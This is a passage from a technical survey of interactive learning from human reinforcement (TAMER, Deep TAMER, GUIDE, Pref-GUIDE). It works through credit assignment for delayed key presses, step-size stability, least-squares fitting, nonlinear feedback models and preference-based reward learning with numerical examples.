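In Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could respond to each placement. In Mountain Car, it acted about every 150 milliseconds, and by the time a trainer had seen something, judged it and pressed a key, the car had taken several more actions. From experience, Knox and Stone judged that a person has time to label each step when steps are several seconds apart, but not when there are several per second.

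*Credit assignment* means deciding which recent moments a delayed press was about. In 2008, Knox and Stone suggested *eligibility traces*, which give the latest action the most credit and each earlier action a fixed fraction less. But the trainer is least likely to have reacted to the latest action. *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic* (2024) makes the general point that if effects follow actions after a known delay, a learner could in theory learn faster by giving the most credit to an earlier moment. In 1972, A. Harry Klopf described credit curves of this kind, shaped like an upside-down U.

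For Mountain Car in 2009, Knox and Stone replaced the traces with a probability density f over the trainer's delay. The credit for a step is the probability that the press was about it, which is the area under f between the end and the start of the step:

c = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = (time since the step ended) to x = (time since the step began)

The calculation assumes that each press refers to only one step, so the credits add up to 1. Knox and Stone expected this to be wrong at times, but thought the effect would be small because the credit is spread over several steps anyway. They also set f to zero for delays under 0.2 seconds, assuming nobody can respond faster, and cited William Hockley's 1984 study of response times in visual searches.

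The Mountain Car agent used Uniform(0.2, 0.6), which makes every delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds equally likely. If a press arrives just as a step ends, the credits are:

| Step (ms before the press) | Overlap with 200–600 ms | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0–150 | none | 0 |
| 150–300 | 100 ms | 100/400 = 0.25 |
| 300–450 | 150 ms | 150/400 = 0.375 |
| 450–600 | 150 ms | 150/400 = 0.375 |

If the same press arrives 75 ms into a step, the credits are 0, 0.0625, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.1875, starting from the current step and working backward. The agent keeps a window of recent steps and drops each one when its chance of credit is close to zero.

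Knox and Stone also gave a gamma(2.0, 0.28) density as an example:

f(x) = x · e^(−x/0.28) / 0.28²

This density rises quickly to a peak at 0.28 seconds and then falls away in a long tail, with a mean of 0.56 seconds. The tail allows for occasional slow responses, which the uniform density rules out. The density also allows delays under 0.2 seconds. Shifting it 0.2 seconds later prevents this and gives the six most recent 150 ms steps credits of 0, 0.05, 0.17, 0.19, 0.17 and 0.13, with 0.29 left for all older steps.

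When actions are slow, the exact shape of the delay distribution hardly matters. The 2014 grid experiments had steps of about 800 ms and used Uniform(0.15, 0.4), in seconds. A press 0.5 seconds into a step gives that step all the credit. A press 0.3 seconds in gives 0.6 of the credit to the current step and 0.4 to the previous one.

The density also has to account for what people wait to see before they press, which reaction times alone do not reveal. In *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), people trained a neural-network version of TAMER to play the Atari game Bowling. The agents learned better with a uniform density from 0.28 to 4 seconds (nine trainers) than with a gamma(2.0, 0.28) density (eight trainers). Trainers probably waited to see how many pins fell, and so pressed 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin they were judging. The gamma density gives only about 1%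 of the credit to events in that range, while the uniform density gives them just over half. The comparison was small, but this difference is large enough to make the explanation plausible. A designer should therefore time trainers on the actual task before choosing a density.

### Weighting the features or splitting the press

Once it has the credits, the agent can use them in two ways. The 2009 algorithm weights the features. It combines the features of the recent steps into one list,

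x̄ = Σ c × x

and then runs lines 3 and 4 with x̄ in place of x. One press makes one example. Because the model is linear, w·x̄ is equal to the weighted average of the predictions for the individual steps, and the update moves this average towards the trainer's number.

The later versions split each press among the steps it might concern. Each step's label is the sum of c × h over all the presses that might concern it, and the agent fits its prediction for that step to the label. *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) mentions the change in a footnote and describes the old method as making a separate example from every recent step. This does not match the 2009 pseudocode, in which the agent first adds the steps together.

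Suppose the three steps with credits 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375 share no features and start with predictions of 0, and the trainer presses "good" once. If the agent weights the features and repeats the update until the error is gone, the predictions end up at 0.73, 1.09 and 1.09, and their weighted average is 1. If the agent splits the press instead, the predictions end up at 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375.

The methods also treat repeated presses differently. Suppose the trainer quickly presses "good" three times, and one step has a credit of 0.375 for each press. With splitting, the step's label is 3 × 0.375 = 1.125. With weighted features, the agent gets three examples that each have a target of 1, so its prediction approaches 1 sooner, but the target stays the same. In the 2014 experiments, where the agent split the presses, Knox and Stone told the trainers that pressing faster made the feedback stronger.

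Splitting delays learning, because the agent can't use a step until no further press can apply to it. With the Mountain Car density, that is 0.6 seconds after the step ends. But each example then simply pairs features with a number, so the designer can use any regression method. Knox, Stone and Breazeal split the presses for Nexi, which made predictions by averaging similar past examples instead of using a linear model.

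### Does a one-step error hurt actions more than states?

Even a good delay density will sometimes credit a press to a neighbouring time step. This might harm a state-action model more than a state model. Neighbouring squares are similar, so a press credited to the wrong square still helps the model learn about nearby squares, but the actions "left" and "right" have no such similarity.

Suppose the robot on the six squares goes left from 5 to 4, then right from 4 back to 5. The trainer presses "good" for coming back, but the agent wrongly credits the earlier move left. In a state-action table, "left on 5" now scores 1 and "right on 4" still scores 0.

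In a state model, the praise is meant for square 5 but is credited to square 4. Suppose the model is smooth, so that a press about one square also counts 0.6 as much for the squares next to it and 0.13 as much for those two squares away. Square 4 then scores 1, square 5 scores 0.6 and square 6 scores 0.13. The error for square 5 is smaller than it would be in a table, as expected from the argument. But the robot chooses its move by comparing the scores of the squares it could enter next. From square 5, it can go left to square 4, which scores 1, or right to square 6, which scores 0.13, so it goes left, as it does with the state-action table.

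The argument is even weaker on a straight run. If a trainer praises each move as a robot crosses a long row of squares to the right, and the agent credits the praise to the step before, the credited action is still "right". A state-action model therefore learns the correct lesson, one square early. A state model gives its highest score to the square the robot has just left, so the scores of the squares ahead and behind favour turning back or, at best, fail to favour going on.

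When a button press is credited to the wrong step, the harm depends more on whether the action changed between the two steps than on whether the model includes actions. In Mountain Car, the car usually pushes in one direction for many 150 ms steps, so most one-step errors still credit the correct action. With an agent that constantly switches direction, these errors would often credit the wrong one.

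This argument rests on worked cases rather than experimental results. Knox and colleagues did encounter the problem with Nexi, which needed time to accelerate whenever it changed its action, so the trainer was still watching the old movement while the robot recorded the new one. They made turns last 2.5 seconds and other actions 1.5 seconds, and had the robot repeat its previous action when predictions tied, to reduce the number of changes. Their remedy is consistent with the idea that timing errors do harm when the action changes, but all of their models took actions as input, so the study cannot settle how they compare with models that use only states.

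### How large can the step size be?

Suppose the agent makes the same move again and again, and the trainer gives the same number h each time. Write e for the error before an update. The update changes the weights to w + αex, so the new error is

h − (w + αex)·x = e − αe‖x‖² = (1 − α‖x‖²)e

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared features. Each repetition multiplies the error by 1 − α‖x‖². The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so α must be above 0 and below 2/‖x‖².

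For the placement with one hole and two rows, ‖x‖² = 1 + 4 = 5, and the limit is 0.4.

| Step size α | Factor | Error at each successive press |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −1, −0.5, −0.25, −0.125 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | −1, 0.5, −0.25, 0.125 |
| 0.4 | −1 | −1, 1, −1, 1 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | −1, 1.5, −2.25, 3.375 |

At 0.5, the trainer's fourth "bad" meets a prediction of −4.375, and the model gets worse with every press.

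In real Tetris the limit varies greatly from move to move. For example, the features might be the column heights, the maximum height, the differences between neighbouring columns and the number of holes. On a level board, laying the long straight piece flat, away from the walls, raises four columns and the maximum by 1 and changes two differences by 1, so ‖x‖² = 7 and the limit is 0.29. Standing the same piece upright in the middle changes one column height, the maximum and two differences by 4 each, so ‖x‖² = 64 and the limit is 0.031.

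If the board is level except for a gap one column wide and four rows deep, away from the walls, dropping the upright piece into it clears four lines at once. Nine column heights and the maximum height fall by 4, and two height differences shrink by 4, so ‖x‖² = 192 and the limit on the step size α is about 0.010. A step size of 0.1 would work well for the flat piece but overshoot badly on this four-line clear. One remedy is to divide α by ‖x‖² before each update, so that every press removes the same fraction of its error.

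Credit assignment with weighted features does not tighten the limit, because a weighted average of several feature vectors is never longer than the longest of them and is often much shorter.

In their 2014 grid task, Knox and Stone used a model with almost separate features for each cell and a step size of 0.2. With these features, ‖x‖² is about 1, so the largest stable step size is about 2, ten times the one they used. Each update removes roughly a fifth of the error.

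Staying below the limit guarantees only that an update reduces the error for the current example. The update can still increase the error for another example that shares a weight, as the two Tetris placements showed.

### Following the trainer or averaging out mistakes

A stable step size can still be a poor one. Consider a single action with one feature that is always 1. The update becomes

new prediction = (1 − α) × old prediction + α × h

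so the prediction is an average of past presses in which the latest has weight α, the one before it α(1 − α), then α(1 − α)², and so on. Older presses fade away. This is useful when trainers change their standards, as Knox and Stone expected them to, but it also means that the average never contains many presses.

If a trainer means to press "good" but hits the wrong key 20% of the time, the presses average 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.8. If these mistakes are independent, the prediction eventually varies around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.8 × √(α/(2 − α)).

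| Step size α | Presses needed to close half the gap after the trainer changes | Standard deviation of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.46 |

With α = 0.5, the agent adapts almost immediately when the trainer changes their mind, but one or two mistaken presses can make it rank a good action below a mediocre one. With α = 0.01, mistaken presses have little effect, but the trainer has to press 69 times to move the agent halfway to a new standard.

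The agent could instead reduce the step size as it learns. If α is 1/n for the nth press, the prediction is the plain average of all presses, and its standard deviation after 100 presses is 0.08. But if the trainer then changes, the prediction needs another 100 presses to move halfway to the new average. No schedule fixed in advance avoids this tradeoff, because the agent can't tell from a single surprising press whether the trainer has changed or made a mistake.

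In 2008, Knox and Stone's Tetris agent stopped improving well below the level of the best autonomous players, some of which used the same features. They suspected that updating with a constant step size was the cause, but described this analysis as informal. They also suggested that a linear function of these features might be good enough to describe a strong policy but not to predict a trainer's numbers. A least-squares fit to the same presses would help separate the two explanations, since it removes the step size and keeps the features.

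### Fitting all the presses at once

*Batch least squares* stores every example and finds the weights that minimise the total squared error, Σ(h − w·x)². The solution is

w = (Σxxᵀ + δI)⁻¹ Σhx

Here xxᵀ is a table of the products of every pair of features, and δ is a small number that keeps the weights from getting large when there are few examples. The method doesn't use a step size.

For the two Tetris placements, least squares with δ = 0 gives weights of −3 for a hole and 1 for a row. These fit both presses exactly, but it is unwise to take two presses so literally, since the agent would now build upwards for the sake of it. With δ = 1, the weights are −0.5 and 0. These are more sensible, because the trainer disliked a placement with a hole and two extra rows but liked one with an extra row, so the hole was probably the problem. Gradient descent, with weights of −0.1 and −0.08, has so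 far barely distinguished holes from rows. Given a choice between making a hole and adding two rows, an agent using these weights would make the hole, because −0.1 is higher than −0.16, whereas one using the least-squares weights would add the rows.

The amount of computation depends on the number of features, d. Adding a press to the sums takes about d² multiplications, and solving for the weights takes about d³. For the 2008 Tetris agent, which had 22 features, that is about 500 and 11,000 multiplications, which a computer can easily do in the second or more between pieces. Several of the autonomous Tetris learners that Knox and Stone compared with TAMER updated in batches. One fitted its weights by least squares to data from five games, and the best observed as many as 500 games before each update. Knox and Stone thought this was probably because the game is so random.

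An intermediate method is to run gradient descent over the stored presses many times. Knox and Stone did this in 2014 with the old Mountain Car data, making 100 passes over each trainer's log with a step size of 0.001. Repeated passes approach the least-squares fit if the step size is small enough.

For a trainer who changes, batch least squares has the same weakness as the plain average, because it gives the first press as much influence as the last. *Recursive least squares* with a *forgetting factor* λ, a number slightly below 1, removes this weakness and also avoids solving the whole system again. It minimises a sum in which each press counts λ times as much as the one that came after it. The agent stores a d × d matrix P, the running version of the inverse in the batch formula, and after each press computes

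g = Px / (λ + xᵀPx)

w ← w + g(h − w·x)

P ← (P − g xᵀP) / λ

The list g replaces αx in gradient descent. It gives each weight its own step size, which depends on what the agent has already seen.

With λ = 1 and P starting as the identity matrix, the "bad" press on the placement with x = (1, 2) gives weights of (−0.17, −0.33). The "good" press on x = (0, 1) then gives (−0.5, 0), the same answer as the batch method with δ = 1. The second press lowered the hole weight from −0.17 to −0.5 even though it was about a move without a hole. This happens because P records that the hole and the extra rows appeared together, so evidence in favour of extra rows counts as evidence against the hole. Gradient descent would leave the hole weight unchanged on the second press, because it changes only the weights of features present in the current example.

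| Method | Multiplications per press, roughly | With 22 features | Influence of old presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | d | 22 | Fades at a rate set by α and the features |
| Batch least squares | d² to add the press, d³ to solve | 484 and 10,648 | Stays equal |
| Recursive least squares | d² | 484 | Fades by a factor of λ per press |

With a forgetting factor λ, recursive least squares again involves a tradeoff between following changes in the trainer's feedback and averaging out mistakes. If the only feature is always 1, it converges to exactly the gradient update with α = 1 − λ, so a factor of 0.99 corresponds to a step size of 0.01, and a factor of 0.9 to 0.1. Its advantage over the gradient update is that it can separate the effects of features that change together, which doesn't help when a trainer is both inconsistent and changeable.

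Forgetting also causes trouble with rare features. Each update divides P by λ, and nothing offsets the division for a feature that does not appear. If the Tetris agent plays so well that it makes no holes for 100 presses, the entry of P for holes grows about 170-fold with λ = 0.95. The next press about a hole then changes the hole weight far more than it should, and if the trainer hits the wrong key, the agent may start to favor moves that make holes. A designer can prevent this by capping P or by forgetting only in the directions that the new example covers.

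Recursive least squares makes better use of each press than gradient descent does, and its extra arithmetic is trivial for a model with a few dozen features. Gradient descent becomes attractive as the model grows. In 2014, Knox and Stone used 4,803 features to estimate long-run value in Mountain Car. For a reinforcement model of that size, gradient descent would need about 5,000 multiplications per press, recursive least squares about 23 million, and a fresh batch solution about 110 billion.

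## When is a linear model not enough, and what replaces it?

Knox and Stone's 2008 Tetris agent stopped improving after about three games, and they suspected the linear model as well as the constant step size. The model's 22 board features might be enough to describe a strong strategy but not to predict a trainer's reinforcement signal.

The record of other Tetris programs fits this suspicion. Szita and Lorincz also used a weighted sum of these features, but they searched directly for weights that produced good play, without using the sum to predict anything. Their program reached 348,895 lines per game. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis used the features to predict long-run value, and their program peaked at 3,183. The TAMER agent averaged about 66. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis fitted their weights by least squares to batches of games, so a constant step size cannot explain why they fell so far short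 of Szita and Lorincz. Knox and Stone also found that earlier programs that fitted a value function tended to get worse after their peak, eventually clearing less than half as many lines.

### Matching numbers and matching an order

A myopic agent only needs its model to rank the best action first. Least squares minimizes the squared error over all the trainer's reinforcement values, and the model with the smallest error can still rank the wrong action first.

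Suppose the trainer gives −1 to any placement that makes holes, whether one or four, and −0.5 to a placement that adds a row without making a hole. The features are the number of new holes and the number of added rows.

| Placement | Trainer | Weights −1 and −0.5 | Least squares (−0.29 and −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One row | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| One hole | −1 | −1 | −0.29 |
| Four holes | −1 | −4 | −1.18 |

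Weights of −1 and −0.5 rank adding a row above making a hole, as the trainer does, but they miss the number for four holes by 3, which gives a total squared error of 9. The least-squares weights reduce the error to 0.53, but with them the agent prefers making a hole to adding a row, the reverse of the trainer's preference. The features can express the right order, but least squares chooses weights only by their squared error.

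A trainer may also be more generous on a low board than on a nearly full one. Adding the same amount to the feedback for every action in a state doesn't change the actions' order, but a model that has to match the feedback values must learn that amount too. The 2008 state-change features can't represent a trainer who praises nearly everything, because that would take a constant feature, which cancels out when the agent subtracts one feature list from the other.

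Sometimes a better feature solves the problem. In the example, a yes-or-no feature for making any hole would be enough. More flexible models are for designers who don't know which feature is missing.

### Three presses and five models

Knox, Stone and Breazeal taught the robot Nexi several behaviours, including stopping about two feet from a movable marker, the distance at which people usually talk. Suppose the trainer judges the action "stay" once at each of three distances, as "bad" at 0 feet, "good" at 2 feet and "bad" at 4 feet. The best-fitting straight line through these judgements is flat, so a linear model predicts mild disapproval at every distance, including the one the trainer praised.

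| Model | At 2 feet | At 2.5 feet | At 8 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Radial basis functions | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Nearest neighbour, as on Nexi | 1.00 | 0.94 | −0.50 |
| Locally weighted line | 0.57 | 0.38 | −5.00 |
| Gaussian process | 0.75 ± 0.45 | 0.54 ± 0.58 | 0.00 ± 1.00 |

All four alternatives predict approval at 2 feet. They differ most at 8 feet, where the trainer has said nothing. (Wherever a model needs a width, the table uses one foot. The Gaussian process assumes that presses have a noise variance of 0.25.)

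### Radial basis functions

A *radial basis function* is a feature that measures how close a state is to a fixed centre c:

φ(s) = exp(−‖s − c‖² / 2σ²)

A Gaussian radial basis function is 1 at its centre and fades to 0 over a distance set by σ. The designer spreads centres over the state space, and the agent learns a weight for each. With centres at 0, 2 and 4 feet, the weights that fit the three presses are −1.18, 1.32 and −1.18.

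The prediction is still a weighted sum of features, so gradient descent, its step-size limit and least squares all work as before. Using this model means assuming that the trainer's judgement changes smoothly over distances of about σ. It predicts 0 far from every centre, as if the trainer had no opinion there.

Knox and Stone used these features in Mountain Car, where the state is the car's position and velocity, and their model took a state and an action as input. Each of 19 trainers trained three agents for 20 episodes each, with the first agent as practice. The comparison was Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that used the same kind of features but learned from the task's own reward. For the first five episodes, the human-trained agents did better than a version of Sarsa(λ) tuned to perform well over 20 episodes, and after that they did about equally well. So a linear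 model was good enough for this task once it had suitable features.

The method's main drawback is the number of centres it needs. Ten per dimension gives 100 for Mountain Car, which has two dimensions, but would give 10²² for the 22 Tetris features. The method therefore suits only tasks whose states can be described with a few numbers.

### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour model stores the labelled examples and does no fitting. It predicts the feedback for a new state by averaging the labels of the k most similar examples.

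On Nexi, Knox and colleagues used two state features, the distance to the marker and its angle from the robot. They kept a separate set of examples for each action (turn left, turn right, move forward and stay), so a press about turning left did not affect predictions for turning right. They set k to the square root of the number of examples for that action, rounded down. With 9 examples, a mistaken press counts for at most a third of a prediction, and with 100 examples, at most a tenth.

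The model also shrinks the labels of more distant neighbours towards 0. It multiplies each label by the larger of 1 − d/2 and 1/(1 + 5d), where d is the neighbour's distance from the new state. Knox and colleagues added this so that a few early "bad" presses would not make the robot avoid an action everywhere. The second formula hardly matters, because it gives the larger number only when d is above 1.8. The model rescales both features to run from 0 to 1, so two states within the range seen so far are never more than 1.41 apart.

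Knox trained all five behaviours himself. The robot learned to keep a conversational distance after 9.5 minutes of active training. The quickest behaviour took 4.7 minutes and the slowest, going right up to the marker, took 27.3. Knox taught the slowest one first, when he had less practice and a worse strategy, so these times do not show which behaviours are harder to learn.

He also taught it before he and his colleagues added an alarm that sounded whenever the marker left the range of the motion-capture cameras. While the marker was out of range, the robot went on using the marker's last known position, so the model stored the trainer's presses with the wrong state. This was the most common reason for failed sessions.

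Wrong and outdated examples are a particular problem for a model that never discards any. In 2009, Knox and colleagues had recommended learning methods that give recent feedback more weight, because trainers change their standards, but Nexi's model weighted early and late presses equally. This may not have mattered in sessions of a few minutes with a single expert trainer. Memory and computing time were not a problem, since Nexi's slow actions produce only a few hundred examples in ten minutes.

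### Locally weighted regression

*Locally weighted regression* also stores every example, but it fits a small linear model for each prediction instead of taking an average. For a new state q, it finds the weights w that minimise

Σ K(q, xᵢ)(hᵢ − w·xᵢ)²

where K is large for examples near q and small for distant ones. A local line can follow a trend, which an average flattens out. It can also follow a trend too far. At 8 feet, the line depends almost entirely on the presses at 2 and 4 feet, and it continues their downward slope to −5, a number the trainer has no key for. A designer can prevent this by penalising large weights or by limiting predictions to the range of the keys.

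*Locally Weighted Learning For Control* recommends the method for robots because it avoids interference between old and new data. The two Tetris placements that shared a height weight are an example of this interference. With local models, a press about one region of the state space leaves distant predictions almost unchanged. However, every prediction requires a new regression, which takes about nd² + d³ multiplications for n examples and d features.

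With human teachers, it has mostly been used to learn from demonstrations. Grollman and Jenkins taught robots by demonstration with an online version, locally weighted projection regression, which Knox and colleagues mention in that context. None of the Tetris, Mountain Car, Nexi or Bowling agents used it to learn from button presses.

### Gaussian processes

A *Gaussian process* gives each prediction with a measure of its uncertainty. The designer chooses a function k(x, x′) that states how strongly the feedback for two inputs should be related before any presses arrive. If K holds these values for every pair of stored examples, k(x) holds them for the new input and each stored example, h is the list of labels and σₙ² is the assumed noise in the trainer's presses, then

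mean = k(x)ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹h

variance = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k(x)

At 2 feet, the mean is 0.75 rather than 1 because the model allows for a mistaken press. At 8 feet, the standard deviation is back to 1, its value before any feedback. The agent can therefore tell an action the trainer considers neutral from one the trainer has never judged. A nearest-neighbour model could predict 0 for both.

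An agent that can estimate its uncertainty could try actions it is unsure about or ask for feedback on them. In 2015, Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues modelled a person's ratings of robot grasps with a Gaussian process and asked for a rating only where it would be useful. An agent can also show its uncertainty to the trainer. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues studied whether people give more and better feedback when one version of an agent shows its confidence in its actions and another shows its past performance. According to Knox and colleagues, the displays changed both the amount of feedback and how well the agents learned.

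The variance measures how much feedback the agent has received near a state, but not whether the trainer was consistent. Its formula does not include the labels h, so ten contradictory presses about a state reduce it as much as ten that agree. A designer can re-estimate σₙ² from the data, but a single value still treats the trainer as equally reliable in every state.

Gaussian processes also require a lot of computation. Fifteen minutes of Mountain Car produces 6,000 steps. If each step becomes an example, K has 36 million entries, and solving the equations from scratch takes on the order of 200 billion multiplications. Sparse online versions reduce this work by keeping only a limited set of representative examples.

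### Deep TAMER's neural network

None of these models works well on raw images. In the Atari game Bowling, Warnell and colleagues gave the agent the two most recent screens in greyscale, each 160 by 160 pixels, or 51,200 numbers in total. A linear model can learn that a bright pixel in a certain place is good, but not that a ball in one place is good only if there are pins in another. Comparing whole screens does not help much either, because nearly identical screens can require different actions.

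A neural network can learn its own features, but it usually needs a lot of data to do so, and the trainers sent about 1,000 presses in a session. Deep TAMER splits the network into two parts to reduce the number of weights it has to learn from these presses.

The first part is an *encoder*, which compresses the two screens into 100 numbers. Warnell and colleagues trained it before any person was involved, on screens from an agent that acted at random. They paired it with a second network, the decoder, which rebuilt the screens from the 100 numbers, to form an *autoencoder*. Training adjusted both networks to reduce the squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. Warnell and colleagues then discarded the decoder and froze the encoder's 76,035 parameters.

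This step assumes that the features needed to reconstruct the screen also help predict the trainer's feedback, which need not be true. A bowling ball covers only a few pixels, so an encoder could leave it out with little increase in reconstruction error. The encoding was evidently good enough in Bowling, however.

The second part is a small network with two layers of 16 units each and one output for each of the four actions: do nothing, move up, move down and bowl. It has about 2,000 weights, which are all that the agent learns from the trainer. One pass through the network gives Ĥ(s, a) for every action, and the agent picks the action with the highest value. A press corrects only the output for the action the agent took, although all four outputs share the layers beneath.

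For each press h and each recent step, the loss is

w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

where w is the step's credit for the press. With about 20 steps per second and delays of 0.2 to 4 seconds, a single press applies to around 76 steps, each with a weight of about 0.013.

In Deep TAMER, every step that a "good" press might refer to has a target of 1, and the credit determines how strongly each prediction is pulled towards that target. This differs from both splitting the press and weighting the features. Warnell and colleagues thought this approach was closer to what trainers mean, since a person who presses "good" is judging particular actions rather than an average.

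The agent also reuses each press, storing it with the steps it might concern in a *feedback replay buffer*. It updates the network whenever a new press arrives, and also every 10 steps with a random sample from the buffer. Trainers pressed about once every 25 steps, so 100 steps include about 4 updates from new presses and 10 from stored ones. The buffer has no size limit, and the agent samples old and new presses alike. This helps it learn more from scarce feedback, but it also keeps relearning judgements that the trainer may have abandoned.

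### Fifteen minutes of Bowling

Nine people each trained a Deep TAMER agent. They first played two games of Bowling, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. Another nine people followed the same procedure with the original TAMER algorithm, which used a separate linear model for each action.

After 7 minutes of training, the Deep TAMER agents' average score passed their trainers' average. After 15 minutes, it passed the score of a professional game tester. Six of the nine agents played better than their own trainers, and the other three did about as well. The linear agents did not learn a useful policy.

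Two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, Double DQN and A3C, also learned nothing useful in 15 minutes. Even after days of training, several such methods had scored only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270. Bowling suits a human trainer particularly well because the game's reward arrives long after the throw, whereas a person can see immediately that a ball is heading for the gutter.

The experiment shows that people can train an agent from pixels in 15 minutes. How much of the improvement came from the network is unclear, because Deep TAMER also changed the loss and reused old feedback, and the linear agents had neither advantage. A linear model on the encoder's 100 numbers, with the same loss and buffer, would have made a more informative comparison. The agent's win over its trainers is also less impressive than it sounds, because each trainer's score came from only two games.

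Unlike a Gaussian process, a neural network does not provide a measure of uncertainty. A designer can estimate uncertainty by training several networks and checking where they disagree, as in the later FRESH system.

### GUIDE's stand-in for the trainer

Deep TAMER needs a list of possible actions because its network has one output for each. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that choose continuous quantities, such as the coordinates of the next place to go, so its feedback model takes the action as an input along with the screen.

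They also replaced the keys with a mouse, which the trainer moves over a window to give a rating between −1 and 1 at every step. Because the feedback is continuous, the system uses a fixed delay instead of credit assignment. It matches each rating to what the agent was doing 2 seconds earlier in Bowling and 1 second earlier in the other tasks. The researchers chose these delays by trying the system themselves, and used them for every trainer.

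During the first 10 minutes, GUIDE adds the trainer's rating to the task's own reward, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called DDPG learns from the total. Meanwhile, a separate network learns Ĥ(s, a) by regression on the ratings, using four out of every five episodes for training and the fifth to check for overfitting. When the trainer leaves, this network supplies the ratings so that DDPG can keep learning for another 10 minutes. TAMER, by contrast, uses its model of the trainer to choose actions.

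Fifty adults with no knowledge of the tasks or the algorithm took part, for $20 each. They trained agents on three tasks from images:

- **Bowling**, in a version where the agent sets the ball's starting position, when to steer it and in which direction
- **Find Treasure**, in which the agent explores a maze it can only partly see, with a reward of 10 for the treasure and −1 for each step
- **Hide-and-Seek**, in which the agent has to catch a programmed opponent in a maze

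In Bowling, all the methods performed about equally well. In the mazes, GUIDE agents trained by the 15 people with the best scores on a set of cognitive tests had success rates up to 30 percent higher than those of DDPG alone, and up to 50 percent higher than those of a version of Deep TAMER adapted to continuous actions. Across all 50 trainers, GUIDE's success rate was up to 40 points higher than that of the adapted Deep TAMER.

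These results do not show that continuous ratings are better than key presses, because GUIDE's agents also received the task's reward and looked far ahead (γ = 0.99), while the Deep TAMER agents did neither. Zhang and colleagues inspected the stand-in network's predictions for new episodes, which seemed reasonable, but they did not run GUIDE without the network for the second 10 minutes, so its contribution is unclear. The reported correlation between test scores and agent performance also needs checking, because it is given as 7.522 and correlations cannot exceed 1.

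### Why Pref-GUIDE turns ratings into comparisons

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) addresses inconsistent ratings in the stand-in's training data. Ji and Chen reanalysed the ratings from the 50 GUIDE trainers and found that the same person often rated nearly identical behaviour very differently at different times. They suggest that trainers first reward an agent for exploring at all, and later expect it to head for the goal.

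A trainer whose standards rise as the agent improves could mislead a regression. Suppose that early on the trainer gives 0.1 for standing still and 0.5 for exploring. Later, when the agent is better, the trainer gives −0.5 for exploring and 0.5 for heading towards the treasure. If both periods contribute equally, the average for exploring is 0, so the network learns that standing still is better, even though the trainer preferred exploring whenever the two occurred close together.

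Pref-GUIDE keeps only these local comparisons. Each clip contains three consecutive images and the agent's actions, so the input is again states and actions. The method takes a window of 10 consecutive clips, which covers 5 seconds, and compares all 45 pairs. The clip with the higher rating counts as preferred, unless the ratings differ by less than 5% of the feedback range (0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1), in which case the pair is a tie. The window then moves forward by one clip.

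A network r learns to predict the winners with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Only the difference between r(A) and r(B) matters. A difference of 1 means A is preferred 73% of the time. If the trainer becomes stricter and every rating falls by 0.5, the comparisons stay the same. Pref-GUIDE therefore fits an order instead of numbers. The Tetris model also needed an order, but of different actions in one state, whereas Pref-GUIDE ranks clips from neighbouring moments.

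Ten minutes of feedback contains about 1,200 ratings, which yield around 10,800 different pairs. The pairs add no information to the ratings and leave some out, because the method never directly compares a clip from the first minute with one from the ninth.

Ji and Chen recruited no new trainers, but took the agents as they were when the GUIDE trainers stopped and continued training them with the comparison model for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in each maze. With feedback from the 15 people who had scored best on the cognitive tests, the comparison model beat GUIDE's regression in all three tasks. With feedback from all 50, it was slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure. Performance also dropped when Ji and Chen removed either the 5-second window or the allowance for ties. So comparisons help when a trainer's standards drift, but they don't correct for feedback that is unreliable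 from one moment to the next.

Ji and Chen used voting to handle unreliable feedback. Each of the 50 trainers' models votes on every pair of clips, and a final network learns from the share of votes for each clip. This version did best with both groups of trainers, and in the two mazes it beat a reward that experts designed by hand. Pooling everyone's comparisons to train a single model worked better in Bowling but worse in the mazes. However, each maze agent trained by voting benefits from more than eight hours of feedback from 50 people, while a GUIDE agent uses 10 minutes from one person.

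Comparisons have become the usual way to learn a reward from people's judgements. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into learning from demonstrations, goals and preferences, with no separate category for numerical ratings. But a model of comparisons leaves the overall level of the reward undetermined, since adding 1 to every predicted reward changes none of the predicted comparisons. This is harmless for a myopic agent, but Pref-GUIDE's agents add up their rewards over time, so a higher level can give a long episode a larger total than a quick success.

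## Should the agent seek the next reinforcement or the long-run total?

The designer makes an agent myopic or far-sighted by setting the discount factor γ, usually without the trainer knowing the setting exists.

### Teaching a policy or a goal

With γ = 0, the fitted function Ĥ already is the policy, so the agent has nothing to learn beyond the regression. The designer can therefore use any standard method for choosing features and checking the fit. However, Knox and Stone point out that Ĥ can then represent a policy but not a goal, so the trainer has to manage every move. If the robot on the six squares has never had feedback near square 1, praise for docking does not help it choose a move there.

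With γ near 1, the trainer can convey the goal itself, for example by giving 0 for the move that docks the robot and −1 for every move before it. The agent then works out the route, and may find a better one than the trainer had in mind. If somebody blocks the usual route, the agent can look for another, since the goal hasn't changed.

A far-sighted agent can also learn from a trainer who gives +1 for every move the trainer would have made and −1 for every other move. This feedback conveys only a policy and is probably closer to what people do. A high γ therefore lets the trainer communicate a goal but doesn't ensure that the trainer will.

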